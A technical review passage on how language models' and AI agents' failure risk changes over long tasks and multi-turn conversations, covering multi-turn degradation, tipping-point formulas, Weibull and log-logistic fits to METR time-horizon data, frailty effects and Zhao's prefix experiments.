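Performance also doesn't drop on every kind of task when the work is spread over several turns. The models translated a German document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when it arrived all at once. Each pair of sentences can be translated on its own, so a wrong early guess is unlikely to harm later work.

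The users were simulated, and the tasks all had fairly definite answers. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, since their simulated user always eventually supplied everything the model needed. But a real user might notice a wrong assumption and correct it, which the simulated user was not meant to do.

### Repeating the test on newer models

Laban's team later repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onwards. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10–20% on the Python tasks.

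In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same six tasks to GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. In 977 of 2,989 comparisons, the model did clearly worse when the instruction arrived in pieces. To test whether the models' own replies were responsible, the researchers replayed the user's messages from each finished conversation, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again.

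Removing a model's own earlier answers raised scores by only 2.7 points on average across 2,973 conversations. The gain may have been small partly because some answers contained useful work, so removing them did harm as well as good. Replacing the answers with text of the same length gave almost the same result on a smaller sample, which suggests that their content mattered more than their length.

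Some effects were much larger than the average. Li, Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time, letting the model rewrite everything after it. Most replacements changed nothing, but 63.7% of the conversations had at least one that improved the result. With about six attempts per conversation, some would improve by luck, so the researchers also reran conversations without any edit, using Qwen3-14B. The edited ones still improved more. A few damaging replies among many harmless ones would fit the idea of a polluted context better than the idea that length itself makes the model worse.

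The model's replies may also be secondary. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, and proposes a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. Removing the model's replies gave only a small average gain, which supports this explanation. But the restatement experiment suggests the explanation is incomplete, because GPT-4o still did worse after a bad conversation even when the final message spelled everything out.

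The loss also occurs on factual questions. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest of the models tested but lost an average of 5.4 points when questions arrived in pieces, even with a search system supplying documents. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and found that GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. But follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so this drop is weaker evidence that conversation history affects failure.

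Damage can also accumulate when the risk of a new failure does not rise. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, through eight rounds of changes to a program. Between 40% and 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. If each change had the same small chance of breaking something and nobody repaired it, the programs would still get steadily worse.

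### Small internal errors that add up

A model's output can be correct at every step so far while errors build up in the calculation behind it. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, attribute these errors to attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier token gets when the model computes the next one. On a repetitive task such as adding long numbers, the model should attend to only a few digits at a time. If it gives slightly wrong weights to many similar tokens, the errors add up, and the model writes a wrong token when their total crosses a threshold.

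In their model, the largest error in an answer has q independent components. Each is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation that grows in proportion to the task's length c. The answer is correct if the combined size of the components stays below the threshold. A second parameter, r, describes how noisy the model is. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

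The table compares this formula, with r = 0.0001, to a constant risk that gives the same accuracy at length 100. The value of r is only for illustration.

| Task length | Accuracy with a threshold | Accuracy with constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 95.5% |
| 50 | 98.2% | 79.5% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 40.0% |

Under the threshold model, accuracy stays close to perfect and then falls quickly. Raju and Netrapalli found this pattern in about 200,000 prompts covering eight tasks, including reversing lists, multiplying numbers and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They report that a constant error rate per token fits the results poorly. They tested three 2025 models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The threshold formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different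 lengths, but it fitted once the prompt prescribed a method.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can't explain the flat start, because it would make the hazard appear to fall with length. But the hazard rises between short tasks and long ones, and may not rise within a run. A model reversing a list of 200 items has all 200 in its context from the first token it writes, so its risk could be higher throughout. Scores for whole answers don't show whether the risk grows during a run or is higher from the start. The formula also doesn't measure the effect of visible mistakes, because it counts an answer as wrong as soon as it contains one.

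Raju and Netrapalli point out that writing a token removes small errors, much as rounding does, because the model has to choose one symbol. That would explain the near-perfect scores on short tasks. They also improved accuracy on multiplication by having the model label each digit with its place value, which made it easier to attend to the right digit. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

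### A formula for when output turns bad

Johnson and Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, have proposed a tipping point that depends on the content of the conversation. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), they derived it for a single attention head, one of the many units that carry out attention in a language model. They extended it to complete models in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026).

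The formula represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers. B stands for typical good output, D for typical bad output and P_i for each item already in the conversation. The dot product of two vectors, such as P_i·B, is larger when they point in similar directions. Where tipping is possible at all, which requires B·D to be larger than B·B, the output turns bad after n* good items:

n* = Σ (P_i·B − P_i·D) × exp(P_i·B) / [(B·D − B·B) × exp(B·B)]

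This version sets a scaling constant to 1. The result is rounded up to a whole number, and a negative result means the output is bad from the start. The sum covers the whole conversation so far, so earlier text that resembles D brings the tipping point closer. In Johnson and Huo's two-dimensional illustration, B is (0.8, 0), D is (0.9, 0.5) and the conversation contains two neutral items at (0.4, −0.3). Adding two items at (0.2, 0.2), which lean towards D, gives an n* of 1, while adding two at (−0.2, −0.2) gives 4.

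In the main test in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), the formula predicted only whether bad output would come immediately or after a delay. It was right in 19 of 21 cases, which came from putting three loaded questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, to seven models. The models were old and small, with 124 million to 12 billion parameters, and included GPT-2, which had no safety training. In the earlier version of the test, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13.

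Johnson and Huo argue that the same mechanism operates in ten commercial chatbots, but their evidence is that the formula resembles patterns in harmful replies collected by a campaign group. They did not calculate tipping points for those chatbots. The work appeared in the journal *Patterns* in October 2026. Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reported that a simple formula predicts when chatbots will get out of control, but the tests support a much narrower claim about small models.

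Johnson and Huo also analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who reported psychological harm. The odds of an undesirable reply were higher when more of the earlier conversation had been undesirable (odds ratio 4.7, where 1 means no difference). The length of the conversation had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.04). Path dependence would predict this, but the analysis used message labels and did not test the formula's vectors.

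Frailty could produce the same pattern, if some conversations are riskier from beginning to end because of their subject or the user's state of mind. Those conversations would have more undesirable content both early and late, even if the early content had no effect on what followed. The share of undesirable content in the whole conversation would also predict the next reply better than the latest message alone, because it gives a better estimate of how risky the conversation is. An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the earlier replies while keeping the user's messages the same.

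## The view that risk falls or levels off as a run continues

Risk can also fall during a run. An agent that has understood its instructions and found a workable approach may be past the most likely causes of failure, so later work would be safer than the first few minutes. In a milder version of this view, conversations get worse at first and then level off.

### A curve that lets the hazard change

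Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's time-horizon data in January with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis. An agent's success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

The scale λ is the length at which the success rate has fallen to 37%. The hazard is proportional to t^(k − 1), so the shape k controls how it changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's half-life model. The hazard rises if k is above 1, as it does for machine parts that wear out, and falls if k is below 1, as the risk of death does after infancy. With k at 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time t doubles.

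Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for the human professionals. Better models had a longer λ but no lower k, so their hazard was lower at every length but did not fall more steeply. Hamilton repeated the analysis in February on new METR data that included Claude Opus 4.5, and the findings hardly changed.

His suggested explanation is that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while agents keep making random errors throughout. The fitted curve supports only a weaker claim. If people have a k of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 90 minutes, 37% of those who get through the first five minutes still fail before the 90th minute, compared with 48% under a constant hazard.

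Hamilton warned that he was estimating two correlated numbers from limited data, especially for early models that failed almost immediately. He also wrote of "task time/difficulty" because long tasks tend to be hard, and Zhao shows that mixing easy and hard tasks can alone produce the same decline. A further problem with the human figure is that METR's human testers often failed for irrelevant reasons, according to its January note on the limits of its method (METR, 2026).

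Errors in the human times also make k look too low, because they weaken the measured relation between task length and success. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for these errors in a Weibull curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.6 would cut the 50% horizon by 39% and lengthen the 80% horizon by 9%. Those changes imply that k rises from about 0.5 to about 0.66. METR considers the correction very uncertain, but on these figures the errors explain only part of the apparent decline in hazard.

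### Better odds on long tasks, worse odds on short ones

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted Hamilton's result and gave up his own assumption of a constant hazard. The table shows the difference this makes when the 50% horizon stays the same. The middle column uses Ord's typical value for agents, and the last uses Hamilton's value for people.

| Task length relative to the 50% horizon | Success with k = 1 | Success with k = 0.6 | Success with k = 0.37 |
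|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.2% |
| One tenth | 93.3% | 84.0% | 74.4% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times | 6.3% | 20.3% | 31.4% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 6.3% | 19.7% |

An agent with a falling hazard does better on very long tasks than Ord's original model predicts, but worse on short ones. A low k is therefore preferable for someone who needs an agent to finish an occasional huge project, but not for someone who needs near-perfect results on small jobs, who would want a high k.

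Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a Weibull curve has an extra parameter to adjust and so always fits at least as well as an exponential one. But the models all attempted tasks from the same collection, so a quirk of those tasks could lower every estimate of k. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from separate sets of tasks would be.

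Ord was also puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A low k would produce that pattern, so he expected the model's k to be close to the human value, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents. Ord suspected noise, because there is little data on any one model.

On other tasks, the risk of failure can rise as a run continues. In *Beyond pass@1*, the model Mistral Nemo completed 53.5% of short tasks but only 12.1% of medium ones, compared with the 28.6% expected if the risk stayed constant.

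### Two curves that agree except on very short tasks

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve, which survival analysts call log-logistic because it uses the logarithm of task length. Each curve fitted better for seven of the 14 models. In its March analysis, which included models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, METR found that the two curves predicted results about equally well on groups of tasks left out of the fit. But Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on the log-logistic one.

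The log-logistic formula is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^β)

where T50 is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. Suppose that both curves have a 50% horizon of ten hours and the same slope at that point. If k is 0.6, β has to be 0.83. Between two and a half hours and 20 hours, the two success rates then differ by no more than about two percentage points, which is hard to detect with a few hundred tasks.

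On a six-minute task, the success rates are still close, at 95.7% for the Weibull curve and 97.9% for the log-logistic. But both curves are almost flat at that length, so a small difference in success means a large difference in task length. The Weibull curve reaches 99% at 31 seconds and the log-logistic at 2 minutes 24 seconds, nearly five times as long. The gap widens as k falls, to about twentyfold when k is 0.31. With a constant hazard, the 99% horizon would be almost nine minutes.

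METR's tasks cannot show which curve is right. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, but its whole collection has about 230. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score 99%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates near one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

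The shape of the log-logistic curve can also distort the more familiar horizons. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there make the whole fit shallower. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones.

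Difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and neither curve can reproduce this. Nguyen and Fithian found that a more flexible curve, with one shape shared by all the models, predicted unseen results better than a logistic curve with a shared slope. Extending either two-parameter curve down to tasks of a few seconds is therefore largely guesswork.

### Conversations that drift and then settle

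Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, made a similar case about conversations. They measured drift as the difference between the model being tested and a reference model, GPT-4.1, that had the same conversation history and the user's original goal. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible continuation y:

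D_t = Σ q_t(y) × log(q_t(y) / p_t(y))

Here q_t is the tested model's prediction at turn t, and p_t is the reference's. The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical. If the tested model gives two words equal chances and the reference gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51.

Their equation for how drift changes from one turn to the next is

D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

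The function g is the systematic change caused by the model's imperfect memory, η_t is a random disturbance no larger than ε, and δ_t is the effect of any reminder of the goal. The equilibrium D* is the level at which the expected change is zero. If g pushes high values down and low values up, drift stays near D*:

|D_t − D*| ≤ ρ^t × |D_0 − D*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1, and δ̄ is the average effect of the reminders. If ρ is 0.5, ε is 1 and there are no reminders, the starting distance from D* halves at each turn until only a fluctuation of at most 2 remains.

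The bound assumes that something pulls the model back, so it can't show that real models behave this way. It also fails when reminders are so strong that δ̄ is larger than ε, because the last term is then negative and the bound eventually requires a distance below zero. Dongre and colleagues offer the equation as a way to interpret their results, not as a general law.

In the first experiment, models had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, within a word limit. Over eight turns, the user made requests that conflicted with these instructions, such as asking for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. The second experiment used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in shopping and air travel. The tested models played the customers, so it measured whether a simulated customer kept to its goal. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama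 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B, all from 2024.

Drift fluctuated but did not keep growing in either experiment. In the customer-service tasks, reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%. Average scores for how well the customers kept to their profiles and goals, as judged by another model, o1, rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. With the reminders, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B.

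Dongre and colleagues also looked for a restoring force by plotting the change in drift at each turn against its current level. The slopes were negative, meaning that high values tended to be followed by falls. But this would also happen if drift at each turn varied randomly around a fixed average, independently of earlier turns, in which case the slope would be −1. The slopes without reminders were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. With reminders, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B was −2.44, which would mean that each deviation led to a larger one in the opposite direction, so drift would not settle.

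Medical researchers have met the same problem. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* explains that trials of blood-pressure drugs often seemed to show that the drugs worked best in patients with the highest initial readings, but the pattern disappeared under a suitable analysis. The better evidence for a plateau is that drift did not grow over the eight to ten turns observed.

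### A steady level can still be a dangerous one

A larger experiment on newer models also found a plateau. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, for yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals. Each item came alone or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, most of them the same. A one-sided history changed the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and 50 earlier verdicts had no more effect than five. Five one-sided verdicts also had the same effect wherever they came in a 50-turn conversation.

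The content of the history mattered here, but its length beyond five turns did not. Similarly, when Laban and colleagues split instructions into pieces, nearly all the harm appeared with the first split.

If the chance of failure depends only on the amount of drift, the hazard levels off when drift does, but it may then be much higher than it was at the start. Suppose drift raises the hazard from 0.1% to 1% per turn after the fifth turn and then stops. About 62% of conversations will fail within 100 turns, compared with 9.5% if the hazard had stayed at 0.1%. In *ThReadMed-QA*, the share of wrong answers to patients' questions roughly tripled by the third question. Even if it rose no further, each later answer would be about three times as likely to be wrong as the first, though harder follow-up questions may account for some of the increase.

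Drift from a reference model is also an imperfect measure of failure. Harmless differences in wording raise the divergence, while a mistake that both models make leaves it unchanged. GPT-4.1 had the same conversation history as the tested models, so if that history misled them all in the same way, the divergence would not rise. The average can also hide a minority of conversations that are getting much worse.

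Eight or ten turns may be too few to catch drift that starts late. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured persona drift in long coding sessions and found almost none in Claude Sonnet 4.6 at step 5 but a clear shift by step 25.

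## What success rates on tasks of different lengths can and cannot show

Hamilton and Ord compared METR's success rates on tasks of different lengths and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works. But those rates don't show when a failed run went wrong, and a long task may be harder than a short one from the start.

Comparing success rates by length is least informative when length means the number of actions the agent took, because runs that are going wrong tend to last longer. *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that, on a set of research questions, agents using a DeepSeek model succeeded in 88.7% of runs that ended within 20 actions but only 6.9% of runs that took 61 to 100.

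*InteractiveWorld* (2026) instead took each task's length from a reference solution, which the agent's behaviour cannot affect. Across 120 tasks and eight models, success was still lower on longer tasks, but the paper describes this as an association, not proof that length causes failure. METR's human completion times are also unaffected by the agent's behaviour, but they cannot prove that length causes failure either.

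### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

Frailty, the unobserved difference in difficulty between tasks, can make risk appear to fall when it is constant in every task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a hazard of 0.1 per minute and the other half 0.01, and that neither figure changes during a run. The chance of lasting t minutes is then e^(−0.1t) on a hard task and e^(−0.01t) on an easy one. The average hazard among the runs still going is

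h(t) = (0.1 × e^(−0.1t) + 0.01 × e^(−0.01t)) / (e^(−0.1t) + e^(−0.01t))

| Minutes | Runs still going | Share of those on hard tasks | Average hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.055 |
| 10 | 63.6% | 28.9% | 0.036 |
| 20 | 47.7% | 14.2% | 0.023 |
| 30 | 39.5% | 6.3% | 0.016 |
| 60 | 27.6% | 0.4% | 0.010 |

The average hazard falls by more than 70% in half an hour because the hard tasks fail first and leave mostly easy ones behind.

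The same arithmetic applies to METR's curve, even though the curve doesn't follow runs minute by minute. If half the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy, agents will complete 63.6% of 10-minute tasks and 39.5% of 30-minute tasks. A Weibull curve through those two points has a k of about 0.66, which is within the range Hamilton found for leading models, even though the risk of failure is constant within every task in the example (k = 1).

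Demographers have known about this effect for decades. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, discuss released prisoners, whose reoffending rate falls the longer they have been out. This can happen even if each prisoner's risk is constant, because those who have not reformed return to prison sooner, so the reformed make up a growing share of those still out. The average risk can even fall while everyone's risk is rising. In another of their examples, two groups have steadily rising death rates, but the overall rate drops for a while as the frailer group dies out.

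METR's tasks seem to vary widely in difficulty, even when they are similar in length. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimated a separate difficulty for each task with a method from educational testing. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

Moss also argued that this variation makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figure was 15 minutes and Moss's was 0.8 minutes. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, so their varying difficulty already affects the result. Moss agreed that the post had misdescribed METR's method. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar statistical model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. He suspected that Moss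 had counted errors in the human times as differences in difficulty, since nobody had timed a person on some of the tasks.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) later suggested that the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, not ten times shorter. The dispute was about how to calculate a horizon. Neither side thought that all tasks of the same length were equally hard, and differences in difficulty are enough to make the hazard appear to fall.

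### Why the curve sets only a lower limit

Zhao worked out which patterns of risk within tasks could produce a given success curve. In Zhao's model, each task has a difficulty Z, and an agent completes a task of length t with probability

p = exp(−Z × (t / s)^k)

Here s is a scale, and k describes how the hazard changes within a task. Z can vary in any way from task to task, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length.

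Mixing easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall faster than it does within a task, but never more slowly. A Weibull curve with a fitted k of 0.6 could therefore come from tasks with a k of 0.6 or higher, such as 1 or 2, but not lower. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, the fitted k was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's figures for leading models.

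For METR's log-logistic curve, the within-task k must be at least as large as the slope β, and the 80% horizon is 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, risk within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. If it is more than a quarter, only rising risk fits the model. No curve of either kind can rule out rising risk, however many tasks METR adds.

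Whether risk appears to rise or fall can also depend on the choice of curve. In METR's older data, the log-logistic curve for GPT-5 has a β of 1.11, which implies that risk rises within tasks. A Weibull curve with the same slope at the 50% horizon has a k of 0.80, which is compatible with falling risk. The two curves are close for tasks near the 50% horizon but differ on much shorter and much longer ones. At ten times the horizon, the log-logistic curve gives a success rate of about 7% and the Weibull curve about 1%.

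### What a second run of the same task adds

Repeated runs of the same task help separate its difficulty from changes in risk during the task. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the agent either always succeeded or always failed. If success depended only on the agent and how long the task takes a human, the figure would have been about 60%. They used this result to improve their estimates of time horizons and did not study how risk changes during a task, but agreement between runs contains information about that too.

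In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, the chance that two 30-minute runs of the same task both succeed is 27.6%, the same as the chance that a single run lasts 60 minutes. They match because, when a task's hazard is constant, two half-hours carry the same risk as one hour. If risk rises during a task, two 30-minute runs carry less risk than one 60-minute run, because the second half-hour of the longer run is riskier than the first.

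Zhao turned this into a formula. If S(t) is the success rate of single runs on tasks of length t, then

P(two runs of the same task both succeed) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

Two 30-minute runs together carry the same risk of failure as one 42-minute run if k is 2, or one two-hour run if k is 0.5.

The table shows three kinds of task that all produce the same success curve, a log-logistic with a β of 0.8. The success rates are for tasks at the 50% horizon.

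| Risk within a task | One run succeeds | Two runs of the same task both succeed | Two runs carry the same risk as one run of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33.3% | 2.4 times the length |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36.5% | 2 times the length |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 43.1% | 1.4 times the length |

If the risk of failure rises during a task, tasks must differ more from one another to produce the same overall curve, so two runs of the same task have the same outcome more often.

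Other researchers have used repeated runs and reached similar results, according to Zhao. Merlet Echavarría measured the task length at which all four runs of a task succeed half the time, and found it 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. In Zhao's model, that implies a k of about 1.6. *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact* (2026), an anonymous paper under review on OpenReview, estimated the spread of difficulty from METR's repeated runs without assuming a particular curve. After correcting for that spread, it found a k above 1, which means that the hazard rose instead of falling as it had before the correction.

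### Whether a long task starts out harder

These methods still compare tasks of different lengths, so treating k as a description of a single run also requires the prefix assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of 24-step tasks and 50% of 48-step tasks. The prefix assumption treats the first 24 steps of a long task as equivalent to a 24-step task, so 90% of the long runs would still be correct at step 24. Then 10% fail in the first half and 44% of the rest fail in the second, so risk rises sharply. But longer tasks might be harder from the start, with only 71% of the long runs still correct at step 24. Then 29% fail in the first half and 29% of the rest fail in the second, so risk is constant. Both cases produce the same success rates, so those rates alone can't show whether risk rises during a run.

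Zhao proved that this problem is general. If making each task longer would lower its success rate, one can always draw a single survival curve through the final results, as if every short task were the opening of a long one. No estimate from the same results can show whether this prefix assumption is true. Final results contradict it only in special cases, such as when agents do better on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

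The pooling-artefact paper acknowledges the same limitation. If a task's difficulty grows as its length to the power b, the paper's method measures a shape of k + b, where k is the shape within each run. A constant hazard within each run (k = 1) with b = 0.5 would give 1.5, which a hazard that rises during the run could also give.

Checking runs partway through would distinguish these possibilities. In the example with 24 and 48 steps, a tester would record whether each long run was still correct at step 24. The short task would also have to match the first 24 steps of the long one, and METR's tasks were not designed that way.

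### The same 24 steps in a short task and a long one

Zhao built a task that meets this condition. The prompt gives a starting number and two lists. At each step, the model multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. For example, if the current number is 3 and the entries are 2 and 1, the result is 7. Every result is a single digit, and the model has to report them all. The 24-step version is exactly the first half of the 48-step version.

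The first experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2025, with reasoning turned on. Zhao generated 100 instances of the task and ran each one eight times at each length. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 when it continued to step 48. It did worse in the long version on 65 instances and better on 17, with no difference on the other 18.

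If length made no difference, each instance would be as likely to favour the long version as the short one. Zhao therefore flipped the signs of the 100 differences at random, 20,000 times, to see how often chance would produce such a large average. It did so in fewer than 1 in 10,000 repetitions.

Later experiments gave the same result on new instances and with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The longer tasks for gpt-oss-20b had 96 steps because it made almost no early mistakes on 48-step tasks.

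| Model and settings | Steps compared | Drop in the share of correct runs when the task is twice as long | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | First 24 | 15.5 points | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, temperature 1, new instances | First 24 | 14.0 points | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | First 24 | 12.8 points | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, recommended settings, new instances | First 24 | 9.5 points | 5.1 to 14.1 |
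| gpt-oss-20b, recommended settings | First 48 | 31.5 points | 26.0 to 36.7 |

The prefix assumption therefore fails on this task. At its recommended settings, Qwen3-8B did about equally well on the first six steps of the short and long versions, and most of the difference came just before step 24. Among runs with no mistakes before step 19, 1.8% went wrong on steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, and 13.4% did when it continued to step 48. The size of the gap is uncertain because the rate for the short version was 5.4% on another set of instances.

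On steps 25 to 30, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate was 1.6% in the 48-step version of the task and 7.2% in the 96-step version. The last entries in a list may be easier to find than the same entries in the middle of a longer list, but that can't fully explain this gap, because steps 25 to 30 are in the middle of the shorter task.

Zhao counted 69 of gpt-oss-20b's longest runs as failures because they produced no usable answer. If all 69 were counted as correct on the first 48 steps, the drop would still be at least 22.8 points.

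### Longer lists and fresh starts

The long version has longer lists than the short one and also requires the model to report more results. To separate the effects of these differences, Zhao gave the model 48-entry lists but asked for only the first 24 results. This required an extra sentence in the prompt, so Zhao added the same sentence to the short version as a further control.

| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
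|---|---|---|
| Adding the sentence | −3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Making the lists twice as long | 11.5 points | 16.9 points |
| Asking for twice as many results | 1.3 points | 11.4 points |
| Total drop in accuracy | 9.5 points | 31.5 points |

Longer lists had the largest effect on both models. They account for 54% of the drop on gpt-oss-20b and more than the whole drop on Qwen3-8B, where the extra sentence seemed to help slightly. The last change also removes the extra sentence, so it doesn't exactly isolate the effect of the number of results. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far less text than the long inputs researchers usually use to study loss of accuracy.

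Qwen3-8B also wrote 42% more tokens when the lists were longer, so the cause may be the longer reasoning rather than the lookup. Zhao checked afterwards whether the mistakes could have come from using an entry one or two places away from the right one. This could explain 74 of the 100 first mistakes on steps 19 to 24 of the 48-step version, but because the results are single digits, many mistakes match a wrong entry by chance. In a larger sample of 1,066 first mistakes, 727 matched an entry one or two places away, and 402 matched one five or six places away.

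The effect does not require each step to use the previous result. Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B separate sums with every number written out, so it had nothing to look up and no earlier result to rely on. It got the first 24 right in 99.9% of runs when there were only 24 sums, and 3.6 percentage points less often when there were 48. The drop was smaller than in the chain, but the two are hard to compare because the success rate on the separate sums started so close to 100%.

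Zhao also had the model start fresh from step 24, using a prompt with the correct value at that point and only the second half of the lists. The model's failure rate on each block of six steps was then between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task.

A fresh start can therefore undo the damage on this task, but the experiment doesn't show why, because restarting both shortens the lists and removes the model's reasoning about the first half. In practice, someone would have to know that the intermediate value was correct, since restarting from a wrong one would preserve the mistake.

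### Whether risk rose within the runs

Zhao's task has an answer for every step, which also allows a direct comparison of the two halves of a run. If both halves of each instance were equally risky, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the share of fully correct runs was 49.5 percentage points below that prediction. For gpt-oss-20b on 96 steps, it was 13.2 points below.

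For at least some instances, then, risk grew faster in the second half of the run than in the first. This result doesn't depend on the prefix assumption, because both halves belong to the same runs. The comparison includes only runs with no mistakes so far, so earlier wrong results can't have caused the faster growth, and the comparison doesn't test self-conditioning.

Zhao then compared this direct evidence with estimates from final results alone. In one experiment, following the 48-step runs gave a k of 4.20, while comparing final results on tasks of different lengths gave 7.45. Final results also gave a higher k in the other four comparisons. This error is expected when long tasks are harder from the start, because the method counts the extra difficulty as rising risk.

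In 240 simulations where the prefix assumption held, a difference this clear appeared only once. But the size of the difference is unreliable, because the estimates from final results often reached the upper limit of the range Zhao searched.

Both models are small by current standards, and Zhao tested none of today's leading ones. The task is also artificial and involves no tools. An agent repairing software doesn't usually start with all the material for its later steps, so its first steps might be no harder in a long task than in a short one. But long software tasks may come with longer instructions or larger codebases, which could have the same effect as the longer lists.

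### METR's runs in pairs

Zhao also applied the two-run formula to METR's published runs. The two releases contain 170 and 228 tasks, but they share 155, so they are not independent tests. Zhao focused on models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The older release has five, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the newer one has ten, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 among the additions.

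None of the more than 600 combinations of model and analysis gave clear evidence that the risk of failure falls during a task, but many gave evidence that it rises. The table shows how many models had a 95% interval for k entirely above 1.

| Runs and tasks included | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
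| All tasks weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks on which METR timed people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | not available | 0 of 6 |

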